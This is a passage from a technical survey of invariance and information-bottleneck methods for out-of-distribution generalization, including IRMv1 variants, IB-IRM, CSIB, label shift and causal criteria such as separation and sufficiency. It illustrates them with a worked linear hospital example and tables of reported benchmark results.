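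The evidence that Fishr handles correlation shift thus comes from one dataset, whose design satisfies Fishr's assumptions. For diversity shift, the DomainBed results show that Fishr does little harm, but the procedure for choosing settings would hide much of any harm. The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings per method. For Fishr, these included the step at which the penalty begins, drawn from anywhere between 0 and 5,000 in a run of 5,000 steps. A late start makes Fishr nearly the same as ERM, and the researchers chose settings using data from the test environment, so they could pick a late start when it worked better. They also applied the penalty only to the classifier, partly to save memory and partly because earlier layers may need to adapt to each kind of image. The network can therefore still learn features whose distributions are similar across environments, and the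 dependence on P(X) matters less for such features.

Fishr adds little to the training time (2.7% on PACS), whereas Fish multiplies it by the number of environments.

### A revision of IRMv1

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, start from another weakness of IRMv1. They prove that if the risks in all training environments add up to at most δ, the squared derivative in each is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how fast the derivative changes with w. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no IRMv1 penalty, even if it relies on spurious features. This explains why ordinary training drives the IRMv1 penalty down on Colored MNIST, as Krueger and colleagues observed.

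They would like to extrapolate the penalty as minimax REx extrapolates risks, but the squared derivative of the average loss is not linear in the data distribution, so combining penalties does not correspond to combining environments. They therefore square the derivative for each record first and average afterwards:

J_e = E_e[(dℓ(w·f, Y)/dw at w = 1)²].

J_e is at least as large as the IRMv1 penalty, and it is linear in the distribution. One version of the method penalizes the largest affine combination of the J_e, and the other penalizes their sum plus a multiple of their variance.

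The change replaces a penalty on a mean with a penalty on a mean square, which is Fishr's gradient variance without subtracting the mean. The penalty therefore depends again on noise and on the distribution of inputs. In the linear example, J_e at the causal predictor is 4·s1²·sY², so in pairs A, C and D it is four times as large at the second hospital as at the first. It is also above zero at both hospitals in pair B, where the IRMv1 penalty is zero at the causal predictor. With noisy labels, J_e is zero only for the linear predictor that predicts zero for everyone, so a very large λ would select that predictor.

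Yoshida and Slavakis report that their method had better accuracy and calibration than other IRM variants on simulated data and four image datasets, so the penalty evidently did not make their models useless at the weights they used. In the linear example, though, the new penalty lacks the property that lets IRMv1 find the causal predictor in pair C.

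## Bottleneck penalties and the overlap of invariant features

In pair A the two laboratories are equally accurate, and V-REx, the weighted risk penalty, IRMv1, IGA and Fishr all leave half the weight on the laboratory reading. These methods rely on some difference between the training environments. A bottleneck penalty can remove the reading without one because it penalizes the information in the model's representation, but this also means it can remove the cause instead.

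### What a bottleneck discards

The *information bottleneck* seeks a representation Z of the input that holds as little information about X as possible while still predicting the label. As a penalty, it gives the objective

average risk + g × I(X;Z),

where g is the weight. If Z is a deterministic function of X with discrete values, I(X;Z) equals the entropy H(Z), the average number of bits needed to record Z. Nothing in this penalty refers to environments, so one can compute it on pooled data or on data from a single hospital.

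Federici and colleagues bound the test error by the sum of the predictive information that Z loses and the error of the classifier that works from Z. Under concept shift, if Z loses nothing, the best classifier on the training data reproduces the training P(Y|X), which is wrong at test time. Reducing the classifier's test error therefore requires losing some information that was useful in training.

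What the bottleneck discards also matters. In pair B, the slope of severity on exposure alone is 1 at both hospitals, but the slope on the laboratory reading alone is 0.67 at one and 0.33 at the other.

A second reason to discard features is that Federici and colleagues' bound on the classifier's test error covers only values of Z that occur in both the training and the test data. If Z contains both smoking and a laboratory reading, the bound does not cover patients at a new hospital who have unusually high readings, but it would cover them if Z contained only smoking.

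### Fully and partly informative features

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) divide prediction problems by how much the invariant features reveal about the label. Invariant features are *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known, and *partly informative* otherwise.

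In the linear example, exposure is only partly informative, because the laboratory reading also reflects the unrecorded factors behind a patient's severity. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is partly informative, because colour depends on the label after random errors are added and so helps to reveal those errors. In most datasets labelled by people, the invariant features are fully informative. Someone who labels a photograph "cow" looks at the animal, so the background adds no information about the label unless the animal is too blurred to recognize.

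One might expect the fully informative case to be easier, but in classification both ERM and IRM can fail there. Suppose a shape feature is 1 for cows and 0 for camels, and a background feature is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The background matches the animal in more than half of the training images. Consider a classifier that answers "cow" if

shape + 0.5 × background ≥ 0.75.

A classifier that uses both shape and background, but gives shape more weight, is right on every training image, including cows on sand (score 1) and camels on grass (score 0.5). Because it makes no errors, it is the best classifier in every training environment and meets IRM's requirement. So does every other classifier that gives shape more weight than background, and adding training environments of the same kind does not rule any of them out. But if a new camera records lusher grass as a background of 2, a camel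 there scores 1 and the classifier labels it a cow.

The bottleneck penalty can distinguish these classifiers. If the background matches the shape in 90% of images, the two features together have an entropy of 1.47 bits, and each has 1 bit on its own. Classifying by shape alone gives no errors, while classifying by background alone gives errors in 10% of images, so shape is the smallest representation that gives no errors.

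When features are partly informative, the bottleneck can select the wrong one. Ahuja and colleagues describe a label that depends on two binary causes and noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the causes together predict the label with 25% error, and an effect of the label predicts it with about 10% error. Encoding the causes takes 2 bits and encoding the effect takes 1, so the bottleneck favours the effect. IRM's requirement excludes the effect if its reliability differs between environments.

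Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas. Their method IB-ERM minimizes the entropy of the model's output subject to a limit r on the average risk, and IB-IRM adds IRM's requirement.

### What the theorems assume about covariate shift

*Support overlap* holds for a feature if every value it takes in a new environment also occurs in some training environment. The proportions can change by any amount, so overlap permits large invariant covariate shift. For example, a new hospital can have 90% smokers where the training hospitals had 5%, but it cannot have a level of exposure that none of them had. Wong and colleagues point out that the worst-case loss of an invariant predictor depends on its hardest inputs, because a new environment can consist mostly of them.

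For linear regression, the theory does not require overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, with d inputs, IRM finds the right coefficients from more than 2d training environments, provided the environments differ enough. A coefficient learned on a narrow range of exposures also applies outside that range if the relation is linear.

Linear classification gives less information because a label shows only which side of a boundary a record lies on. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the true label is the side the invariant features fall on, and that noise flips it with the same probability q, below one half, in every environment. They prove that if the invariant features in training are bounded and keep some distance from the boundary, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of q in every new environment.

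The proof compares the true boundary with a slightly tilted one. Suppose there are at least two invariant features, the true boundary passes through the origin, and every training record is at least 1 from that boundary and at most 10 from the origin. Tilting the boundary by about 3 degrees then leaves every training label unchanged. The data could have come from either boundary, so no algorithm can determine which is correct, even with more training records of the same kind. If a new environment contains only records that lie between the two boundaries, a model that uses the wrong one has an error of 1 − q.

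The next table gives their results as limits on how the features may shift. "New values" means values that no training environment contains.

| Task | Invariant features | New values of invariant features | New values of spurious features | Methods that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | fully informative | allowed | allowed | ERM, IRM, IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Regression | partly informative | allowed | allowed | IRM, IB-IRM |
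| Classification | either | allowed | either | none guaranteed |
| Classification | fully informative | excluded | excluded | ERM, IRM, IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Classification | fully informative | excluded | allowed | IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Classification | partly informative | excluded | allowed | IB-IRM |

The fourth row also excludes new combinations of invariant and spurious features. A classifier may then use the background and still be right everywhere, since every image it receives will be like those it already classifies correctly.

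The entropy term makes the difference in the fifth row, but this depends on one more assumption. Each spurious feature must be a linear function of the invariant features plus bounded, independent noise with mean zero. The output of a classifier that uses the spurious feature then includes some of this noise, and independent noise always adds entropy. Because the noise takes both signs, a classifier that labels the training records correctly with the noise will still label them correctly without it. Removing the spurious feature therefore lowers the entropy without reducing accuracy.

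The guarantees also depend on the risk limit r. Ahuja and colleagues set r to the noise level q for classification, and between the noise variance and the label variance for regression. Someone using the method has to choose r without knowing the noise level.

### Variance in place of entropy

Entropy is hard to minimize by gradient descent, so Ahuja and colleagues penalize variance. Among continuous distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so a small variance guarantees a small entropy. Their training objective is

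sum of risks + λ × IRMv1 penalty + g × variance of the representation,

with λ = 0 for IB-ERM. The formal objective adds up the entropy within each environment, but this version can use the variance of the pooled data.

In their theory the penalty applies to the model's output, as in the linear example below, but in a network it usually applies to a hidden layer. As with Fishr, rescaling the features can then lower the penalty without changing any prediction, so the penalty does not directly measure how many features a network uses.

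The variance of the prediction aX1 + bX2 in the linear example is

(a+b)²s1² + b²sY² + b²s2².

Adding g times this variance to the ERM objective multiplies both ERM weights by 1/(1+g). In pair A, a and b both fall from 0.5 to 0.4 at g = 0.25, so the laboratory reading's share of the prediction does not change. This agrees with the theory, because exposure is only partly informative.

The result changes if the model must also have equal risks at the two hospitals, as under V-REx with a very large weight. In pair A this requires a + b = 1, so the term in s1² is fixed and the bottleneck can lower the variance only by reducing b. What remains to minimize is

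(1−b)² + b² + 2gb²,

which gives b = 1/(2+2g). At g = 10, the weight on the reading is 0.05 and the risk at a hospital where s2² = 100 is 1.1, compared with 25.3 without the bottleneck. The bottleneck removes a feature that equal risks left in, although the training data contain no evidence that the laboratory will change. The price is a risk of 0.91 at the training hospitals instead of 0.50.

The table shows all four pairs with equal risks, before and after adding a bottleneck with g = 0.25. Any variance not specified in a column is 1 at the new hospital. Pair D has two solutions before the bottleneck is added, and the table shows the one the bottleneck favours.

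| Pair | Equal risks (a, b) | With bottleneck (a, b) | Risk at s2² = 100, before and after | Risk at s1² = 25, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 25.3, 16.4 | 0.50, 0.52 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 1.00, 1.04 | 1.0, 2.0 |
| C | 0, 1 | −0.2, 1 | 100, 100 | 1.0, 2.0 |
| D | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.57, 0.22 | 3.5, 5.4 | 1.4, 1.8 |

In pair B, requiring equal risks has already removed the laboratory reading, so the bottleneck can only shrink the weight on exposure. The same happens if exposure is the only recorded input. The weight becomes a = 1/(1+g), or 0.8 at g = 0.25, and the extra risk is (1−a)²s1². When s1² is 1, the extra risk is 0.04, which would hardly be noticeable on a validation set from the training hospitals. When s1² is 25, as at a hospital where exposure varies widely, it is 1.0, which doubles the risk. The bottleneck is therefore harmful under invariant covariate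 shift that increases the variance of the cause, even when P(Y|X1) stays the same.

In pair D, the bottleneck increases the weight on the laboratory reading. On the line of solutions it favours, a + b = 1 − b, so a larger b reduces the variance from exposure. As g grows, b rises from 0.17 towards 0.42.

Combining the variance penalty with IRM's requirement raises another difficulty. For any predictor with zero IRMv1 penalty at both hospitals, the risk and variance add up to the variance of Y, which averages 3.5 in pair A. The ERM solution has a risk of 0.5 and a variance of 3, and the causal predictor has a risk of 1 and a variance of 2.5. The weighted objective therefore still selects ERM when g is below 1, and selects predicting zero for everyone when g is above 1. The version with a risk limit selects the causal predictor if r is at least 1 and below 3.

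Variance penalties can also speed up training. In the example with cows and camels, gradient descent on ERM eventually stops using the background, but slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, if the background matches in 90% of images and g is 0.58, IB-ERM reduces the weight on background to 0.1% of the weight on shape, while after the same training time ERM's is still at least 9%.

### Experiments with the bottleneck

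Ahuja and colleagues first tested the methods on small linear problems that other researchers had designed to evaluate invariance methods. On a larger version of the cow and camel task with three training environments, the error rates were 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM, and 0% for both bottleneck methods, IB-ERM and IB-IRM. With six environments, IB-ERM had an error rate of 2% but IB-IRM had 43%, although the theory's guarantee covers both methods. On a regression task with partly informative features and three environments, the mean squared errors were 13.4 for ERM, 13.0 for IB-ERM, 11.2 for IRM and 11.7 for IB-IRM, so the invariance penalty helped and the bottleneck made little difference.

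They then tested four image tasks. The covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST used here has ten classes, each with its own colour. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. In the COCO task, objects appear on coloured backgrounds that match the class in 80% of training images and have new colours at test time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task | Invariant features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
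|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, covariate shift | fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | partly informative | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | fully informative | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | fully informative | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

IB-ERM beats ERM by 7 to 12 points on the three tasks with fully informative features, as the theory predicts. On the covariate-shift digits, IB-ERM does better even when the researchers choose settings using only training-environment data. It still falls well short of the 99.0% scored by a model trained on images whose colours carry no information. The Terra Incognita result comes from one test location and three runs, and ERM's result varies by 4.4 points between runs. Ahuja and colleagues place the photographs in the fully informative group because they assume the labellers ignored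 the background.

On the original Colored MNIST, IB-ERM's rise from 16.8% to 50.2% only brings it to about the level of a model that ignores the image, which scores about 50% because the task has two classes. The researchers also chose the settings for these results using test-environment data. When they used training-environment data instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%.

### When the spurious feature is simpler

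The bottleneck's guarantee assumes that the spurious feature is a noisy version of the invariant one, and therefore more complex. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives two counterexamples in which the spurious feature is simpler.

In one of them, the invariant feature equals the spurious feature plus noise. The label is 1 if the invariant feature is positive, except that some labels are flipped at random.

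| Environment | Spurious feature | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −3 or −1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| Test | 1 | −1 or 3 |

Both features predict the training labels as well as possible. The spurious feature is constant within each training environment, so its entropy there is zero, while the invariant feature has 1 bit of entropy. IB-ERM and IB-IRM may therefore select the spurious feature. At test this feature is always 1, so the classifier always predicts 1 and is wrong half the time. This can happen even though the invariant feature satisfies support overlap, since its test values, −1 and 3, both occurred in training.

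In the other counterexample, the invariant feature takes six equally likely values from −4 to 4, so its entropy is 2.58 bits. The spurious feature has the same sign as the label in training. It is 1 or −1 in one training environment and 0.5 or −0.5 in the other, with an entropy of 1 bit in each. A classifier that uses this sign makes no training errors, but it misclassifies every test example when the sign reverses.

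Deng and Jia generalize the examples by showing that ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail if a linear boundary in the spurious features separates the two labels in all the training data and these features have lower entropy than the invariant ones in each environment. Separation is easy in high dimensions. If each environment has one fixed background per label, three environments contain only six backgrounds to separate. Deng and Jia drew as many random points as there were dimensions, from 100 to 10,000, and gave them random labels. A linear classifier separated them perfectly in all 100 runs at every size.

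The examples depend on linear representations. A nonlinear network could reduce the invariant feature to its sign, which has no more entropy than the spurious feature. The bottleneck penalty would then be the same for both features, so it still wouldn't select the invariant one.

IRMv1 adds little protection when a spurious feature allows a low training risk, because its penalty is then small, as Yoshida and Slavakis proved. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that the bottleneck helps only when there are enough diverse training environments, and otherwise makes the representation more likely to break a condition necessary for generalization. The theorem for fully informative features sets no minimum number of environments, but support overlap imposes a similar requirement, because the training environments together must cover every value of the invariant features that will occur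 later.

### Counterfactual supervision

Deng and Jia's remedy asks a person about altered inputs. Their method, called CSIB, repeats these steps:

1. Train a linear model with IB-ERM.
2. Use a matrix decomposition to separate the directions of the input that the model uses from those it does not.
3. Take one training record and make two copies. Set the directions in use to a large positive value in one copy and a large negative value in the other, and leave everything else unchanged.
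4. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels differ, the model uses invariant features and training stops. If they agree, remove those directions from the data and start again.

The method works with data from a single environment because a person supplies the information that would otherwise come from comparing environments. Deng and Jia prove that it finds a classifier with the lowest possible error under all three relations they study between spurious and invariant features. When the invariant feature depends on the spurious one, they also assume that the spurious features separate the labels.

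The proof replaces support overlap with a weaker condition, that every linear classifier that is optimal for the invariant features in training must also be optimal for them in the new environment. The invariant features can take new values if those values lie clearly on one side of the boundary. For example, if training exposures lie between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3, the condition allows a new exposure of 10. The condition is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it excludes records in the region where the training data don't determine the boundary.

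The method works only if a person can answer the question. An altered photograph may not look like anything recognizable. For a patient, a doctor would have to know whether the disease would change if the laboratory reading did, and the penalties were meant to replace that causal knowledge.

Deng and Jia's experiments varied which feature was simpler. The table gives error rates in percent for three training environments. Ten settings were tried per method, and twenty test records were used to choose among them.

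| Simpler feature | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 44 | 44 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Spurious | 13 | 0 | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| Spurious, with invariant classes far apart | 17 | 2 | 50 | 43 | 1 |

The bottleneck halves ERM's errors when the invariant feature is simpler and raises them to the level of guessing when the spurious feature is simpler. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the penalty depends on an assumption about complexity. The comparison with IRM is less stable. IRM had 50% errors in the second row when Deng and Jia tried three settings per method, but none with ten settings. In a version of that task that mixes the features together, IRM still had 14% errors, while CSIB had none.

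Another of their results weakens the original case for the bottleneck. They repeated the cow and camel task with backgrounds that matched the animal in 95% to 99% of training images. With a single linear classifier and three environments, ERM had an error rate of 45% and IB-ERM made no errors. When they added a linear layer before the classifier, ERM made no errors either. The extra layer doesn't change which predictors the model can represent, so ERM's failure on this task depends on how training selects among classifiers that fit equally well.

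On the original Colored MNIST design, CSIB scored 60.0%, IB-IRM 43.8%, IRM 20.4%, and ERM and IB-ERM 9.9% each. Only CSIB did better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues obtained 67% for IRM and 68% for IB-IRM on nearly the same data, which suggests that tuning affects these scores as much as the choice of method.

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) also uses outside knowledge, in the form of fixed numerical representations of text. Training pulls each image's representation towards the text for its class, draws representations of the same class closer together, and aligns the class averages with the text. The penalty is I(Z;X|Y), the information that the representation Z holds about the image X beyond what the label Y gives, so it does not penalize information about the label.

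This change alone would not resolve Deng and Jia's second counterexample. Without label noise, the spurious feature has zero entropy within each environment once the label is known, while the invariant feature still has 1.58 bits. A conditional bottleneck would therefore also penalize the spurious feature less, and any protection against relying on that feature would have to come from the text.

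## Changing class frequencies and the direction of causation

IRM, V-REx and most of the other penalties are designed to keep features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. That relation can mean the probability of the label given the feature, which changes under label shift, or the probability of the feature given the label, which does not.

### When only the class frequencies change

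Suppose a test agrees with the true diagnosis for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, at two hospitals. Half of the first hospital's patients are sick, and 90% of the second's. Bayes' rule gives the rest:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Positive test | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Sick, given a positive test | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sick, given a negative test | 0.10 | 0.50 |

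A negative result makes disease unlikely at the first hospital but leaves a 50% chance of it at the second, although the test works the same way at both. With equally many patients from each hospital, the total shift is 0.147 bits, which the identity from the first section splits into 0.085 bits of covariate shift and 0.062 bits of concept shift. But the total also equals I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y), where the first term, the change in the label, is 0.147 bits and the second, the change in the inputs given the label, is zero.

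When class frequencies change, V-REx penalizes a rule only if its risk changes too. The rule "sick if the test is positive" is wrong for 10% of patients at both hospitals because the test is equally accurate for both classes, so V-REx does not penalize it. If the test were right for 95% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, the rule's error would be 12.5% at the first hospital and 6.5% at the second, and V-REx would penalize it.

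IRM has a more basic problem, because no features meet its requirement that the chance of disease given the features be the same at both hospitals. The chance of disease given the test result differs between them, and ignoring the test doesn't help, because the overall share of sick patients also differs.

If nobody records exposure, the linear example also contains label shift. In pair A, the variance of severity rises from 2 at one hospital to 5 at the other, while the laboratory reading is still severity plus the same measurement error. The best coefficient on the reading therefore differs between the hospitals. The only coefficient with zero IRMv1 penalty at both is 0, which predicts average severity for everyone and has risks of 2 and 5. ERM's coefficient of 0.78 keeps both risks below 1. With a large λ, IRMv1 therefore discards the only measurement available.

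### Predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects

Which distribution stays fixed often depends on what causes what. *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2022) states the *independent causal mechanisms* principle, under which the distribution of each variable given its causes contains no information about the other mechanisms and does not influence them. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with altitude and temperature. Two regions may have very different altitudes, but the physical process that makes high places cold is nearly the same in both. P(temperature | altitude) can therefore stay fixed while P(altitude) changes.

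Predicting temperature from altitude in a new region involves covariate shift, and a correct model stays correct. Predicting altitude from temperature involves label shift. A reading of 5°C suggests a higher place in a mountainous region than in a flat one, so the model needs adjusting to each region. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls predicting an effect from its causes *causal* learning, and predicting a cause from its effects *anticausal* learning.

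Predicting lung cancer from smoking is causal, and diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is anticausal. The linear example mixes the two, because exposure is a cause of severity and the laboratory reading is an effect of it. Under the principle, the distribution of an effect given its cause can stay fixed when the cause becomes more or less common, but it does not have to. In pair B it changes because the laboratory changes.

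### Three criteria and the graphs behind them

Write Z for the features a model learns and E for the environment. Researchers have tried to enforce three different kinds of independence, for which Federici and colleagues use names from research on fairness:

- *Independence*: Z is independent of E, so the features have the same distribution everywhere.
- *Sufficiency*: Y is independent of E given Z, so the features have the same meaning for the label everywhere. IRM aims at this, although it requires only the conditional mean to match.
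- *Separation*: Z is independent of E given Y, so each class looks the same everywhere.

Adversarial methods target the first and third conditions. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second network to predict the environment from the features, and trains the feature extractor to make those predictions fail. Its conditional version, CDANN, also gives the second network the label, so it targets separation.

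In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) work out when each criterion is appropriate. They assume that a hidden factor affects the input but not the label, and that a hidden common cause links this factor to the label. Environments differ only in the distribution of that common cause. They prove that only three families of causal graph satisfy these assumptions, and that each implies one criterion for the features that the hidden factor does not affect.

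| Family | Example | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: the label causes the features | Eye disease, from photographs of the retina | Separation |
| Confounded outcome: the features cause the label, and the common cause affects the label directly | Whether readers find a review helpful, from its text | Independence |
| Confounded descendant: the features cause the label, and the common cause affects the label only through them | Disease, from a large set of medical tests | Sufficiency |

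The retina example comes from a screening system deployed at 11 clinics in Thailand, where room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops changed the photographs. The disease damages blood vessels the same way at every clinic, so the vessels satisfy separation even if the disease is more common at some clinics. In the review example, the hidden factor is how cheerful the writer is. Book reviewers may be more cheerful than electronics reviewers, and cheerful people may be more inclined to call a review helpful.

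The linear example shows how much the choice of criterion affects the predictor. For each criterion, the table gives the weights (a, b) of the linear predictor with the lowest average risk among those whose output satisfies that criterion.

| Case | Independence | Sufficiency | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.78 |
| Pair B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Pair C | 1, 0 | none | 0, 0.78 |
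| Pair A, exposure not recorded | b = 0 | none | b = 0.78 |

In pair B, all three criteria lead to the causal predictor, so a dataset like it cannot show which one is right. In pair A, the spread of exposure differs between the hospitals, and independence removes exposure from the prediction entirely. The risks rise from ERM's 0.5 at each hospital to 1.5 and 4.5. Separation also removes exposure in pair A and relies only on the laboratory.

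In pair C, enforcing independence yields the causal predictor, but using V-REx does not. No linear predictor satisfies sufficiency exactly, because the label noise differs between the hospitals. When nobody records exposure, only enforcing separation keeps the laboratory reading in the predictor.

### Aligned features and unequal class frequencies

If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses only those features must label the same share p of patients as sick at both. Its error at each hospital is at least the difference between p and the true share of sick patients there. If the true shares are 0.5 and 0.9, the two errors add up to at least 0.4, an average of at least 20%, whatever p is. The imperfect test in the first example has an error of only 10% at each hospital, but it violates independence.

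Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind in 2019. It holds regardless of network size or the amount of data. Perfect alignment is compatible with perfect accuracy only if each class has the same frequency in every environment.

Separation avoids this problem. Federici and colleagues prove that the concept shift remaining in the features is at most the label shift I(Y;E) plus the violation of separation I(Z;E|Y). In the two-hospital example the violation is zero, so the bound equals the label shift of 0.147 bits, and the concept shift is below it at 0.062 bits.

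The remaining difference is easy to correct if we know how common the disease is at the second hospital. At the first hospital, the odds of disease after a negative test are 1 to 9. The odds before any test are nine times as high at the second hospital, so the odds after a negative test there are 9 to 9, which is the 50% in the table above.

### Three versions of Colored MNIST

Federici and colleagues made two variants of Colored MNIST to test the criteria. In the first, which has invariant covariate shift, some digits are more common in some environments than in others, and the label still depends on the digit. In the second, some classes are more common in some environments than in others, and the distribution of digits within each class stays fixed.

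Only the digit and the colour matter for predicting the label, and they have just 20 combinations. The researchers could therefore calculate the mutual information in each criterion exactly and optimize it directly, without a neural network. This gives an ideal result to compare with networks trained on the images. They measured test performance by cross-entropy, which also penalizes overconfidence, and gradually increased the penalty weight to about ten million.

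| Version | What else differs between environments | Criteria that work | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | sufficiency, separation | most stay close to the ideal |
| Digit version | frequencies of digits | sufficiency | IRM is far from the ideal |
| Label version | frequencies of classes | separation | IRM is far from the ideal; CDANN is unstable |

In the digit version, independence fails because both the digit and the colour vary with the environment, and separation fails because the digits within a class differ between environments. Neither does better than an information bottleneck. In the label version, nothing can satisfy sufficiency, for the reason given in the hospital example.

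The researchers attribute IRM's poor result on the digit version to its approximations, since sufficiency itself works there. CDANN has the right criterion for the label version, but its two competing networks don't train reliably. V-REx, which doesn't exactly match any of the three criteria, gives a better trade-off between training and test error on the label version than the bottleneck does. This fits the calculation above, in which risks can stay equal under label shift when errors are equally common in both classes. A method therefore needs both the right criterion and a training procedure that can enforce it, and on these simple images the training procedure often couldn't.

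### Balancing the classes changes what IRM assumes

Wang and Veitch propose g-IRM, a version of IRM for anticausal problems. It weights each record so that the classes have the same frequencies in every environment, then applies IRM as usual. They say that people who use IRM already do this routinely, often without documenting it.

They tested the effect on a reduced Colored MNIST with one bit for shape and one for colour. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, including test. Colour agrees with the label 80% to 95% of the time in four training environments and 10% of the time at test.

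In the first experiment the label causes both bits, shape and colour, and the share of one class is 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% in the four training environments. Plain IRMv1 learns a rule that uses colour. If the signs of its outputs are taken as predictions, it would be right on 42.5% of test cases. When the classes are balanced, its output depends almost entirely on shape, which gives the best possible accuracy of 75%.

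The second experiment keeps the same rates of agreement but reverses the causal direction, so that shape causes the label, and the frequencies of the shapes differ between environments. Plain IRMv1 finds the correct rule, while the balanced version outputs zero for every input. Balancing the classes distorts the relation between shape and label. In the weighted data, they agree 61% of the time in two environments and 72% in the other two, so shape no longer looks invariant.

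Class frequencies vary across environments in both experiments, so an analyst cannot decide from the frequencies alone whether to balance the classes. In the original Colored MNIST, the frequencies don't vary, and both directions of causation describe the data equally well. The two versions of IRM therefore give the same result, so success on that dataset is not evidence for one version over the other.

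The benefit of finding the right features also depends on the causal graph. In anticausal problems, the risk of a classifier that uses those features changes in a new environment only because the classes are reweighted. If the share of sick patients goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk can rise by a factor of at most 1.8. For confounded descendants, the same predictor on those features is best in every environment. For confounded outcomes there is no guarantee, because the common cause affects the label directly and can change how the label relates to even the right features.

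### Why no fixed constraint suits every shift

Many datasets record *attributes* such as the colour of a digit, the lighting in a photograph or the stain on a tissue sample. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort shifts by how such an attribute relates to the label. They write X_c for the causal features, which determine the label.

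| Shift | How the attribute A relates to the label Y | What holds for X_c |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | no relation | independent of A, with or without knowing Y |
| Causal | Y causes A | independent of A given Y |
| Confounded | Y and A share a cause | independent of A |
| Selected | inclusion in the data depends on both | independent of A given Y |

The causal and confounded rows conflict. When the label causes the attribute, the causal features and the attribute are associated only through the label, so the association disappears within each class. When a hidden cause affects both the label and the attribute, the causal features and the attribute are unrelated overall but become associated within a class. Suppose smoking and a gene can each cause a disease, and the gene also changes eye colour. Smoking and eye colour are unrelated in the population, but among sick patients, non-smokers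 are more likely than smokers to have the gene and therefore the eye colour.

From this the paper derives its main theorem, that no single independence constraint on the causal features, the attributes and the label holds for every type of shift. So for any algorithm that enforces one fixed constraint, there is a dataset on which its predictor cannot have equal risk across all the environments that could arise. This is true even with only one attribute. The theorem assumes that the algorithm enforces the constraint exactly, so it does not apply when the penalty weight is small, but a small weight also enforces the constraint less. The constraints are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that satisfies the right one may still use a spurious attribute that nobody recorded.

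When the causal features themselves vary between environments, only the constraints that compare records within the same environment remain valid. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) makes the same point about separation. Even the true causal features violate this criterion if the features of a class differ between environments, for instance because one collection of dog photographs has more large breeds.

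Kaur and colleagues turn the analysis into a method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM):

1. The user states how each recorded attribute relates to the label, or supplies a full causal graph.
2. The method reads off which independences hold for the causal features.
3. Training adds a penalty for each of them, using a measure of the distance between two distributions of features.

They tested it on digits with shifting colour (causal) and rotation (independent), on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys with shifting lighting (causal), and on Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird (causal). The table gives percentage accuracy in the unseen environment and, for Waterbirds, in the worst group. MMD enforces independence, and C-MMD enforces separation.

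| Method | Colour | Rotation | Colour and rotation | Lighting | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| V-REx | 30.3 | 62.1 | 23.3 | 64.7 | 68.8 |
| MMD | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| C-MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 | 65.8 | 77.0 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 85.4 | 84.5 |

CACM's lead comes partly from choosing the right constraint and partly from using more information. On the causal shifts, it uses the recorded colour, lighting or background of each image, while the other methods use only the environment each image came from. C-MMD also conditions on the label, yet scores 29.4% on colour. It compares two environments with similar mixes of colours, whereas CACM can compare red digits directly with green ones. On rotation, CACM uses the environment like the other methods, and its advantage disappears.

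A fairer test keeps the lighting information and changes only the constraint. On the toy photographs, the results were:

| Features independent of lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| overall | 72.7 |
| within each environment | 76.2 |
| within each class | 79.7 |
| within each class and environment (correct) | 85.4 |

The last step adds nearly 6 points because the environments contain different toys, so the causal features vary between them. The same step adds 0.7 points on the digits, where those features don't vary between environments.

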